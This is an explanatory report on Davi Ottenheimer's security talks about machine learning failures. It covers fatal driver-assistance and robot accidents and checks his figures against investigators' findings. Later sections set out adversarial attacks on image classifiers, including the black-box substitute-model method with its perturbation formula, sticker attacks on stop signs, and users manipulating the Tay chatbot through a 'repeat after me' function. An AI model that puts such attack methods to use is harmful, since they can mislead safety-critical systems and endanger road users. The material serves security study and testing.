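# Davi Ottenheimer's conference talks on machine learning security and robot failures

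## The speaker, the talks and the ideas they assume

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer security engineer who gives conference talks on how machine learning fails, how attackers can exploit it and who should be held responsible for the harm. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Ottenheimer also trained as a historian, and his talks often discuss software flaws and boiler explosions within a few slides of each other.

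Most of Ottenheimer's career lies outside AI. He is president of flyingpenguin, the consultancy whose website hosts his blog and slides. His biography for the 2016 talk *Smashing Machine Learning for fun and profit* lists earlier posts at the data storage company EMC, at Barclays Global Investors and at Yahoo, where he worked as a "dedicated paranoid" on the security of hundreds of millions of mobile, broadband and home products. By August 2016 he worked in product security at the database company MongoDB, as he told the audience of *Ground Truth Keynote* (Ottenheimer, 2016). He later became vice-president of trust and digital ethics at Inrupt, which sells software for Solid, a web standard under which people keep their data in personal stores and decide which applications may use it. In his later talks, he presents Solid as part of the remedy for unsafe AI.

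Ottenheimer has a master's degree in international history from the London School of Economics, according to *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile by IANS, a security research firm that counts him among its faculty. This training largely explains his analogies. In *Breaking Bad AI*, Ottenheimer (2020) recalls the Grover Shoe Factory disaster of 1905, after which Massachusetts took two years to pass strict safety laws over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". The talk also dwells on the cotton gin, which he credits to Catharine Greene instead of Eli Whitney. He says Greene hoped the invention would serve freedom, but it led to a huge expansion of slavery. Whitney held the patent, and historians disagree about how much Greene contributed, so the account of her hopes is weak evidence. Whatever she hoped, planters bought a labour-saving device and used it to enslave more people.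 The story can warn a designer that good intentions do not determine how buyers will use a product, but it does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

### The talks

Ottenheimer speaks mainly to hackers and corporate security staff. BSides Las Vegas is a community-run hacker conference, and Kiwicon was a New Zealand one. The RSA Conference in San Francisco is a large trade event. OWASP, a non-profit for software security, has local chapters, including one in Orange County, California. The dates below come from flyingpenguin's list of appearances and the organisers' pages.

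| Date | Venue | Title | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2016 | BSides Las Vegas | Great Disasters of Machine Learning | Machines without safety controls repeat avoidable human disasters, only faster |
| November 2016 | OWASP Orange County | Smashing Machine Learning for Fun and Profit | Attackers can already break the systems that industry is marketing |
| 18 November 2016 | Kiwicon X | Pwning ML for Fun and Profit | Making machine learning safe means breaking it more |
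| 25 July 2017 | BSides Las Vegas | Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War | All learning models have flaws, and some flaws kill |
| May 2018 | Private event | Security in a World of Intelligent Machines | Invited lecture; only the title is public |
| 8 March 2019 | RSA Conference | Top 10 Security Disasters in ML | Integrity has overtaken confidentiality as the main security problem |
| 6 August 2019 | BSides Las Vegas | AIs Wide Open | Flawed automation already kills people, with little accountability |
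| 25 February 2020 | RSA Conference | Breaking Bad AI | No AI project should go ahead without a security assessment |
| 20 May 2021 | RSA Conference, online | Top Seven AI Breaches | Careless automation brings more risk than benefit |
| April 2023 | RSA Conference | Pentesting AI | Six tests can expose false certainty in AI systems |

RSA Conference's speaker page, *Davi Ottenheimer*, lists one more RSA talk, "How to Delete Data for Realz", on 16 February 2017. It falls outside this report's subject. Ottenheimer gave the Cold War talk a second time at a big-data conference in Santa Clara on 29 August 2018.

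Ottenheimer's interest in the subject predates 2016 and continued after 2023. According to flyingpenguin's list of his talks, he spoke to San Francisco auditors about attacks against machine learning as early as September 2013. After the last RSA talk, the list includes a March 2024 appearance on AI weaponry at a national security conference, an April 2025 talk on Solid and language models, and a June 2026 talk on the "ethical red lines of AI".

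Ottenheimer has published the slides of most of these talks, but they don't record everything he said. At Kiwicon, three consecutive slides carry the heading "Reinforcement Learning Defeat" and no argument in words. The 2016 keynote is better documented because a press report by Wagenseil (2016), which flyingpenguin later reposted in full, quotes Ottenheimer at length. In it, he says the driver in that year's fatal Tesla crash was as culpable as the company, a judgement he only hints at in the slides.

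### Terms from machine learning and security

A learning program starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and changes the numbers to reduce the error. Ottenheimer (2016) sorts machine learning methods into the usual three groups in the slides for *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit*.

Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer to predict either a category (classification) or a quantity (regression). A spam filter is a classifier, and Ottenheimer shows its weakness by setting "Viagra pills sale" beside a garbled spelling of the same offer. A filter that has learned the ordinary words may let the garbled ones through. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, such as clusters of similar customers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives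 rewards or penalties, often after a delay, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The course slides in samsclass.info's *AI Risks RSA* compare this to a robot learning to walk.

Developers usually check a model by holding back some of the data during training and testing the model on it afterwards. Ottenheimer presents this holdout method, with some irony, as the machine's "reflective process". A good score on held-back data shows that the model works on similar data, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will work in a new country, with a new camera or against a hostile user. This limit helps explain what he calls the learning expectation gap, the difference between what users think a system has learned and what it has actually learned.

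An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a learning system misclassifies it. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is a picture it labels correctly, the attacker wants a small change *d* for which *f*(*x* + *d*) is a different label. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the computer adjusts the numbers in the classifier's formula to reduce the error. An attacker who knows the formula can instead keep those numbers fixed and adjust the pixels until the classifier gives a wrong label. At the 2019 RSA Conference, Carlini (2019) showed in *Attacking Machine Learning* that a network can be more confident in the wrong label than in correct ones. The network identified pictures of dogs by breed with 67 to 83 per cent confidence, then labelled an altered dog picture guacamole with 99.99 per cent confidence.

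The Kiwicon slides wrongly list a well-known adversarial example, a picture of a bus that a faint alteration turns into an "ostrich", under unsupervised learning. Christian Szegedy, the researcher Ottenheimer credits, was attacking networks that had learned from labelled photographs, which is supervised learning. The error doesn't undermine the demonstration, but someone who learned the three categories from these slides would misunderstand which systems the attack had broken.

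Two older ideas come from security. The first is the penetration test, in which a system's owner authorises someone to attack it to find its weaknesses before anyone hostile does. The second is the three traditional aims of security engineering: confidentiality (data stays private), integrity (data stays correct) and availability (data stays usable). These aims also apply to AI. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* defines security as preventing, among other things, unauthorised disclosure, disruption and modification, and it counts manipulating a model's behaviour as modification.

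In the post announcing his 2019 RSA talk, flyingpenguin's *Top 10 Security Disasters in ML* (2019), Ottenheimer writes that the security industry should have shifted its focus from confidentiality to integrity after 2014. The abstract describes integrity flaws as "looming and untamed", despite great progress on confidentiality and availability. The subtitle, "How Laurel and Yanny Replaced Alice and Bob", refers to this shift. Alice and Bob are the stock characters of cryptography, two people with a secret to protect. Laurel and Yanny are the names that different listeners heard in the same ambiguous audio clip in 2018. Five months after the post, Ottenheimer (2019), in *AIs Wide Open*, marked availability "solved" and confidentiality "solvable", but gave integrity no such label. Availability was still a concern in 2023, when flyingpenguin's *Pentesting AI* (2023) devoted two of its six tests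 to it.

### The argument that recurs

The agenda slide of *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (Ottenheimer, 2016) already outlines the argument that machines repeat human mistakes faster, and that people trust them too early because they easily believe a machine will do better than they would. The only remedy it offers is to "fix sooner rather than later". Later talks make this a job for security workers, who should test learning systems by attacking them and be able to stop them.

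A model fitted to past decisions repeats their patterns, including mistakes and prejudice, and applies them to everyone at once. One of Ottenheimer's examples in 2016 is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of risk scores in American criminal courts. ProPublica found that the scores were wrong 40 per cent of the time and that black defendants were falsely labelled future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. The company behind the scores replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. These findings can both be true. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for each cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms and of misses. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and Ottenheimer's slides don't mention that choice.

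Adversarial examples fit this part of the argument badly, because no person would mistake a dog for guacamole. Ottenheimer's evidence includes both errors that machines inherit from people and errors that people would never make, but his slogan describes only the inherited ones. The difference matters to testers because past human mistakes are a good guide to where a biased model will go wrong but little help in predicting adversarial errors.

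Ottenheimer coined a word for premature trust in machines, which Wagenseil spells "authoritomation" and explains as the transfer of authority to automation. According to the full report at flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer told the 2016 audience that self-driving cars could barely handle a freeway and would not be able to deal with city traffic. The forecast about cities has held up poorly. In his own 2023 slides, he complains about Cruise's driverless cars, which by then were carrying passengers around San Francisco and at times blocking its public transport. His general warning is still a reason to demand evidence before each handover of control, but it does not show that the evidence will never come.

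Ottenheimer sees testing and stopping machine learning systems as work for security professionals. A Kiwicon heading reads "To fix ML safety, we need to break ML more". By 2023 he wanted penetration testers to do more than find holes. In remarks to the trade publication Dark Reading, which he reproduces in *Pen Testers Need to Hack AI… Out of Existence*, he complained that testers were not deciding "whether the application is acceptable". This is the strongest part of the argument because it does not depend on machines being worse than people. Even a system that errs less often than a human driver may run as thousands of identical copies that all share the same error.

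### Angola as a learning failure

*Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War* (Ottenheimer, 2017) makes the most ambitious use of history in the series. Ottenheimer pairs each aim of security with the kind of operation that defeats it: confidentiality with espionage, availability with sabotage, and integrity with subversion. He then gives evidence that engineers have made progress against espionage and sabotage. In 2008 Microsoft reported that encrypting a single database column made a basic query about 20 per cent slower; by 2017 Ottenheimer could present such encryption as routine. A hosting company with a target of 50,000 new servers a month had reached a 100 per cent installation success rate that January. He reports no similar success for integrity, which he calls an unregulated "SNAFU", army slang for a mess that everyone treats as normal.

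Some of his examples are ordinary data tampering. He puts the question "Real?" on charts of temperature and pressure readings, since an operator or program that acts on false readings can do damage without anyone touching the machine. Another example is a campaign against the broadcaster Al Jazeera in which bots produced 71 per cent of the tweets.

The long example is Angola in 1975, where three movements were competing to govern after Portuguese rule. In Ottenheimer's telling, American foreign service analysts saw a domestic contest with no real US security interest. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, dismissed this as "bleeding-heart" analysis and, as Ottenheimer describes it, had closed his "learning model". He wanted a cheap confrontation with the Soviet Union after Vietnam. A stable victory would have cost about $100 million and attracted oversight, so the government budgeted $14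 million for subversion and hid it from the public. Twenty-seven years of civil war followed, and Ottenheimer puts the dead at 500,000.

The comparison is looser than the talk's title suggests. Kissinger's analysts gave him sound information and he overrode it, whereas a model that learns from falsified readings has no accurate ones to fall back on. His refusal to learn also can't explain the whole death toll, since South Africa and Cuba both sent troops, as the slides show, and the Angolan movements had their own reasons to fight.

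The Angola example shows how far Ottenheimer stretches the word "integrity". He applies it to tampered data, to good data that a decision-maker ignores, and to a machine misreading a scene when no one has attacked it. The Tesla crash is an example of the last, and the same slides put it under the heading "Data Integrity Failure Can Kill". Many security engineers would use the word only for data that someone or something has altered. Under the broader meaning, nearly every wrong output is an integrity failure, so the claim that integrity is the great unsolved problem is almost true by definition. One advantage of the broader meaning is that a manufacturer cannot dismiss a fatal error just because no attacker caused it.

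### The 2021 claim about risk and benefit

In *AIs Wide Open*, Ottenheimer asked whether the good of automation outweighs its dangers. Two years later, he answered in the abstract for *Top Seven AI Breaches* that "without careful planning the security risks from automation far outweigh any benefit". He attributes the finding to "many groups accounting for risks in AI" but names none of them. The session was to cover what people could expect of AI, what it had delivered and where it most often went wrong, and a live question session followed. The public abstract does not list the seven breaches.

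A claim that risks outweigh benefits needs figures for both in comparable units, such as injuries prevented and injuries caused, or fraud caught and customers wrongly refused. Seven breaches, however grave, are evidence only of the risks. The opening condition also limits the claim to automation without careful planning. Many people who sell automation would agree that it is dangerous in that case, but would say that they plan carefully.

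## Deaths he attributes to robots and driverless cars

Ottenheimer's main case is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla Model S ran under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, was controlling the car's speed and steering. Brown had been a US Navy bomb-disposal technician. In the slides for *Great Disasters of Machine Learning*, Ottenheimer calls him a "World Class Expert on Risk Margins" and argues that Tesla's marketing left even experts with no margin.

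### Joshua Brown's crash

Ottenheimer's criticism began before the crash. In April 2016 Brown shared a video of a near miss in which another vehicle merged towards his Tesla. He thought the car had rescued him, and admitted that he "wasn't watching" and learned of the danger from its warning chime. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video as an example of the car steering to avoid a collision, which delighted Brown. On 17 April Ottenheimer wrote on Twitter that a human would have noticed the other vehicle far earlier. He puts the first sign of the merge 20 seconds before it happened. He thought the car had reacted late and taught Brown to trust it.

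After the fatal crash, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". It also said a sensor had detected the truck but the system had misclassified it as an overhead sign. Ottenheimer objects that a trailer crossing a road is more like a moving bridge.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) supports neither explanation. It places the sun high in the sky behind the car and cites a witness who told investigators that glare was not a problem. That doesn't rule out poor contrast between a white trailer and a pale sky, but the car's data held no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object.

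The trailer's colour may not have mattered, because Tesla had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for traffic crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none of their braking systems, up to the 2016 models, were designed for crossing traffic. It also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither responded effectively. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had no defect because it had worked as designed.

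Ottenheimer argues that Brown had plenty of time to react. He divides 1,000 feet by 95 feet per second, about 65 mph, and gets roughly 11 seconds. But 65 mph was the speed limit, and his own slide gives the car's speed as 74 mph, or about 108.5 feet per second. At that speed, the car would have covered 1,000 feet in 9.2 seconds. The NTSB used a longer line of sight, 1,132 feet, and calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Ottenheimer's estimate is close to the NTSB's because his low speed nearly offsets his short distance.

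His conclusion still holds after the correction. He gives the car's stopping distance from 60 mph as 108 feet. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so from 74 mph it would be about 164 feet. With two seconds for an alert driver to react, the car would stop in about 380 feet, a third of the distance available. Brown didn't have the full 10.4 seconds to recognise the danger, though, because the witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began to turn. On a later slide in *Security in a World of Intelligent Machines*, Ottenheimer writes that the car had nearly 11 seconds and "used 1". The second figure is wrong, because neither Brown nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

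The NTSB's first cause was the failure to yield by the truck driver, who hardly features in Ottenheimer's argument. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for it. He had used marijuana, but investigators could not establish whether it had impaired him. The second cause was Brown's inattention, which the NTSB attributed to overreliance on automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. His last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash.

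Tesla's design contributed to the crash. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let Brown use it on a road with driveways and cross traffic. It also let him go nearly six minutes without touching the wheel. The NTSB considered steering-wheel contact a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

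### The learning expectation gap

Ottenheimer draws his idea of the learning expectation gap from this crash. Buyers expected a car that had learned to avoid collisions, but it had learned something closer to following a lane and the vehicle in front. He blames "aggressive feature marketing" and test software that Tesla sent to customers' cars without explaining its limits.

The NTSB largely agrees with him. It found that Brown's use of Autopilot showed "a lack of understanding of system limitations" and warned that designers might understand those limits when the public did not. Christopher Hart, a board member, added that the name "Autopilot" could lead ordinary buyers to think they need not pay attention. He also expected impressed owners to test how far they could push the car.

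But Brown's case is only partly an example of the expectation gap. He had read or heard repeated warnings to hold the wheel, and a month earlier he had said on video that he wasn't watching. A driver can know that a system is limited and still stop paying attention, because people are bad at supervising a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Better explanations would close the gap but wouldn't keep drivers attentive. After the crash Tesla addressed inattention more directly than any change to the manual could, by shortening some of the warning intervals and making automatic steering unavailable for an hour if a driver ignored three alerts, unless the driver restarted the car.

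Ottenheimer, citing the Daily Mail, also complains that Tesla waited nine days to tell regulators about the death. Tesla decided when to report a crash involving its own product, though the delay alone doesn't show that it was hiding anything. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 June, more than seven weeks after the crash, and the NTSB learned of the circumstances only then. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers be required to report such crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered them to report serious ones within days.

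He is also right that federal crash investigators examine few road deaths. For 2013, he cites 40 NTSB investigations and 32,719 deaths. He gives the ratio as 0.0007 per cent, but it is about 0.12 per cent.

### One death in 130 million miles

Tesla defended Autopilot by pointing out that Brown's death was the first known in 130 million miles of its use. Ottenheimer calls the claim "intentionally misleading" because it leaves out the human supervision of Autopilot during those miles. He compares Tesla's figure with a national rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles.

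At that rate, 130 million miles would produce an average of 1.08 × 1.3 = 1.4 deaths. If deaths occur independently and *m* is the expected number, the chance of seeing no more than one is *e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). That chance is 59 per cent for a system exactly as dangerous as the national average (*m* = 1.4) and 23 per cent for one twice as dangerous. A system half as dangerous would have about an even chance of at least one death. Tesla therefore had no statistical basis for suggesting that Autopilot was safer, and Ottenheimer could not use the same death to show that it was more dangerous.

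His point about supervision is stronger. Human drivers were supervising Autopilot during the miles Tesla counted, so those miles don't show how the car would do alone. The national average also covers old cars and roads where few people would switch on Autopilot. Ottenheimer offers no evidence that Tesla meant to mislead anyone.

In *Breaking Bad AI*, Ottenheimer goes further and rejects miles driven as a test of safety, comparing it to measuring someone's mathematical skill by how often they add two and two. This is a good objection to a company that boasts about easy, repetitive miles. But calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the cars have driven, and the NTSB asked for more mileage data and details of the systems in use. To be useful as a measure of safety, mileage must be very large and sorted by road, light and traffic.

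### Huang, Herzberg and Banner

Walter Huang died in California on 23 March 2018 when his Tesla hit a barrier. The slides of *AIs Wide Open*, as published by flyingpenguin (2019), quote the preliminary findings: Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes, and in the last three seconds the car sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph without braking. The car had been following a slower vehicle, and once its adaptive cruise control recognised nothing ahead, it began returning to the speed Huang had set. The NTSB later found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not responded. In 2018 Ottenheimer presented this crash alongside an altered speed-limit sign, but no altered sign was involved in it.

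Five days before Huang's death, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ottenheimer writes that the car had six seconds to avoid her and did nothing in that time. His 2023 slides, on flyingpenguin, put the time at 5.6 seconds and add that the software first classified her as a vehicle. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

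These details agree with the NTSB's findings, but the "six seconds" began when the sensors first detected something, not when the software recognised a person in danger. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It treated a collision as imminent only about a second before the impact, and Uber had not set it up to brake hard even then. The company relied on a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the immediate cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

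The evidence from inside Uber makes this the best of Ottenheimer's cases. He quotes a whistle-blower's complaints that Uber ignored an incident in which a car mounted the sidewalk, that its cars hit something every 15,000 miles, and that a vehicle was damaged nearly every other day. He adds that Uber had no safety division, and the NTSB found the same. In December 2016 he had criticised the company over a car that ran a red light in San Francisco. Uber then moved its tests to Arizona, whose governor had advertised the state's light regulation. None of this made Herzberg's death certain, but Uber had ample warning that its cars were not ready to rely on one bored employee to prevent crashes.

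Ottenheimer sums up the 2019 crash that killed Jeremy Banner in Delray Beach, Florida, as "Exact Problem Remains 3 Years Later". Banner's Tesla was travelling at 69 mph when a truck crossed in front of it at about 11 mph, according to the NTSB. Neither he nor the car braked, and the trailer sheared off the roof. The NTSB again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla for still not limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB had asked manufacturers to do in 2017.

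Banner had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before his crash, whereas Brown had relied on it for most of a 41-minute trip. Banner's crash is therefore weaker evidence that attention fades over a long drive, but in both crashes the system failed to detect a crossing truck. In his headings for both crashes, Ottenheimer claims that a Tesla algorithm "decides to decapitate" its owner. Investigators found that in Brown's case the software had not identified the truck, so it made no such decision.

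### The list of "flawed robots"

The 2019 slides on flyingpenguin include twelve entries under the heading "Documented Flawed Robots". Together they account for 365 deaths.

| Entries | Deaths | What the machine was |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams (1979), Kenji Urada (1981), Ana Maria Vital (2009), an unnamed Volkswagen worker and Ramji Lal (2015), Regina Elsea (2016), Wanda Holbrook (2017) | 7 | Factory and warehouse machinery |
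| South African army (2007) | 9 | Anti-aircraft gun |
| Micah Johnson, Dallas (2016) | 1 | Remote-controlled police robot |
| Joshua Brown (2016), Elaine Herzberg (2018) | 2 | Cars with learned perception |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2019) | 346 | Airliners with automatic flight software |

Only Brown's and Herzberg's deaths clearly involved machine learning. The list may help someone studying automation in general, but it can't show how often machine learning systems cause deaths. When a factory robot strikes a worker within its reach, it is usually a sign that guards, lockouts or procedures failed, and engineers understood such failures long before neural networks became common.

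Johnson's entry does not belong under "flawed". He was the suspect in the shooting of police officers in Dallas. Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* describes how police deliberately killed him with explosives that they delivered by robot and detonated remotely. People may object to that use of force, but the robot did what its operators wanted.

Two Boeing crashes account for 95 per cent of the deaths. Ottenheimer describes the aircraft as "Pilotless Planes", although both had pilots. In both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, flight software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and the crew fought it but failed to regain control. Engineers had written MCAS's rules by hand. The crashes support Ottenheimer's worry about integrity, since false data triggered a powerful automatic response.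 The most instructive part of the example, which he loses by calling the planes pilotless, is that having a human on board is no safeguard if the human can't regain control in time.

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha, in South Africa's Northern Cape. Ottenheimer has used the accident in at least three talks. His account comes from *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), which reported that an officer could not shut the gun down "because the computer gremlin had taken over". The article also quotes an army spokesman who assumed the problem was mechanical, but Ottenheimer leaves this out.

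Ottenheimer's figures for the gun changed between talks. In 2020 he quoted a firing rate of 550 shells a minute. On his 2023 slide at flyingpenguin, he inserted "In one-eighth of a second" in brackets before a sentence about the gun emptying its two 250-round magazines. Firing 500 rounds in an eighth of a second would require a rate of 240,000 a minute. At 550 a minute it takes almost 55 seconds, or about 27 if each of the two barrels fires at that rate. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) had already combined an eighth-of-a-second burst with the gun running out of ammunition, so the confusion did not start with Ottenheimer, but he put the two figures into one sentence that neither of his sources could support.

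The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave a different account. He said one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots, in an eighth of a second according to the Mail & Guardian, or "in under a second" according to the South African Government's *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Neither time fits a rate of 550 shots a minute, at which 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds, but a short burst is far more plausible than 500 rounds. Lekota also said the crews had set their guns to manual, with the barrels clamped in position, instead of the electric mode in which a computer enforces the safety boundaries. Technicians had just repaired the gun after a stoppage when it swung left and fired along the line of other guns.

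In January 2008 Lekota announced the result of the army's inquiry. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a mechanical failure had occurred where a selector lever met the gearbox that turns the gun. According to ITWeb, the army and the police ruled out both negligence and a software glitch. The inquiry's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

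Some evidence supports the other side. An engineer named Young told ITWeb that he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials, and that he had heard its manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. The army was investigating its own accident, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* carries an opposition demand that the government publish the full findings. The secrecy leaves some doubt, but trouble in earlier trials doesn't establish what happened to a gun on its manual setting. A broken part is the better-supported explanation. Ottenheimer still blames the gremlin, though his 2023 slide cites a New Scientist article whose web address includes the words "robotic rampage unlikely reason for deaths".

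### Have driverless cars increased deaths?

One of Ottenheimer's 2018 headings reads "Driverless Economics Indicates Deaths Increase". The slide's text gives no figures, but the 2019 slides at flyingpenguin suggest that pedestrians will be less safe because a company will maximise rides per hour, keep its cars in service and treat penalties as a cost of business.

So far, the record of Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, is evidence against him. In its published analyses, the company reports roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it chooses where its cars operate. The figure is also for injury crashes, and even a record of no deaths over 100 million miles would be weak evidence about fatal ones, because Ottenheimer's baseline predicts only about one death over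 that distance. Still, such a large reduction in injury crashes is hard to reconcile with a forecast that safety must be sacrificed to provide rides.

Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused freeway rides nationwide, but continued on city streets. Later that month it issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Ottenheimer warns that a shared software fault can affect a whole fleet, but here the regulator and the company took cars off the freeways before anyone was hurt.

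His warnings have held up better for cars that still need a driver. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* includes a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, in which a Ford in partial automation mode hit a stopped vehicle. The problem therefore isn't limited to Tesla, though the investigators also looked at the driver's drinking. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jury assigned the rest of the responsibility to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone.

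## Attacks and tests on learning systems

Ottenheimer often shows the crashes described above, which no attacker caused, beside demonstrations in which researchers made a learning system fail on purpose. He treats both as evidence of the same weakness. Many of the demonstrations appear in his Kiwicon talk of November 2016, where he sorts them by whether the system used supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning.

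### The ostrich and the stop sign

The best-known example in the talk is the photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made such pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by looking for the smallest change to a picture that would give it a label of their choosing. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, so they minimised a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the network was from giving the chosen label. People can hardly see the resulting distortion, which averaged about 0.0065 over 64 pictures, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

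Random noise does much less damage than crafted changes. The same researchers added noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51 per cent right. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The bus doesn't belong under Ottenheimer's "unsupervised" heading, but one test by Szegedy and colleagues comes closer. They took a network that had learned from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images, added a car detector, and altered pictures of cars until the detector missed them. The detector still needed labelled cars. The attack worked on both kinds of network, so a tester can't learn much from Ottenheimer's three categories about which systems are vulnerable.

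What the attacker knows matters more. Szegedy and colleagues could inspect the networks they attacked, which outsiders usually can't do. Ottenheimer's next example is a no-parking sign that a network reads as "stop". He cites Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, which credits its sign pictures to Nicolas Papernot. The attack behind that article comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which assumes that the attacker can only submit images to someone else's classifier and read the labels it returns.

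The attacker starts with about a hundred handwritten digits, collects the target classifier's labels for them and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then shifts each image in a direction that strongly affects the substitute's output, collects the target's labels for the new images, and trains again. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 digits into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400. The substitutes were mediocre, with 67 and 81 per cent accuracy, but their boundaries between digits were in roughly the same places as the target's.

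Since the attacker owns the substitute, its formula is no secret. The attacker can calculate

*d* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *c*(*x*, *y*)),

where *c* is the substitute's error on image *x* with correct label *y*. In words, every pixel moves by the same amount *ε* in whichever direction makes the substitute more wrong. Many images that fool the substitute also fool the target.

A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24 per cent of the altered digits, against about 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19 and 88.94 per cent. Nearly all the altered road signs fooled the substitute models, but only 64 to 69 per cent fooled the target, which the researchers had trained themselves on German signs. The MetaMind result required changing each pixel by 0.3, almost a third of its range. People could still read the digits, but the change was visible, unlike the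 one in the ostrich pictures.

### Where "90%+" comes from

The bus slide reads "90%+ Effective Attack". Szegedy and colleagues give no such figure; they succeeded with every picture they tried. Ottenheimer probably took it from Popular Science, which reports that researchers fooled a network 97 per cent of the time by altering images by four per cent. Those numbers come from a different attack, described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015). They changed 4.02 per cent of the input values on average, but may have changed those values a lot.

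In the article, "more than 90 percent" refers to other results, including the success rate of voice commands disguised as noise and the drop in an attack's success rate after defenders retrained a network on doctored examples.

By 2019 the claim had grown. In the BSides slides at flyingpenguin, "90% Failure Rates Documented" follows a Tesla crash. But an attack's success rate covers only inputs that someone has altered to fool the system, so it doesn't measure how often a car misreads an ordinary road.

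### Altered signs on real roads

Papernot and his co-authors altered image files rather than physical signs. Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, told Popular Science that an attacker who controlled a car's camera feed wouldn't need subtle changes and could "just show it a stop sign". She also doubted that a car's low-resolution camera would register slight distortions painted on a real sign.

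Her second objection did not last long. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers were visible, but a driver would probably take them for graffiti. Other researchers have since fooled a commercial car's sign recognition with printed signs in real driving conditions.

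Ottenheimer presented his own version in 2018, a speed-limit sign altered to read 105. He proposed three checks, which the slide names only as "Eye Chart", "Sign Shape" and "Max Speed". The eye chart is presumably a test of what the system can read before it drives. The other two would run on the road. A stop sign is an octagon, so a shape check would reject the no-parking sign that the network read as "stop", but it would miss the altered speed limit because that sign still has the right shape. A maximum-speed rule would reject 105 but accept 75 on a street with a limit of 25. To catch that, the car would need to compare the sign with a map or the type of road.

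These checks are useful partly because they are crude. An attacker who has found the right pattern of stickers must also get past a rule that the stickers don't affect.

### Tay and Cylance

Ottenheimer's examples also include attacks on working products. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. Popular Science attributes the abuse to both malicious data and a "repeat after me" function. In his Kiwicon talk, Ottenheimer uses the heading "Bypass Learning: Design Flaw", and he describes the function as a backdoor that neo-Nazis exploited. His explanation is better for the messages that Tay merely echoed, because repeating a sentence requires no learning. Microsoft could have prevented those messages by removing the function, without retraining Tay.

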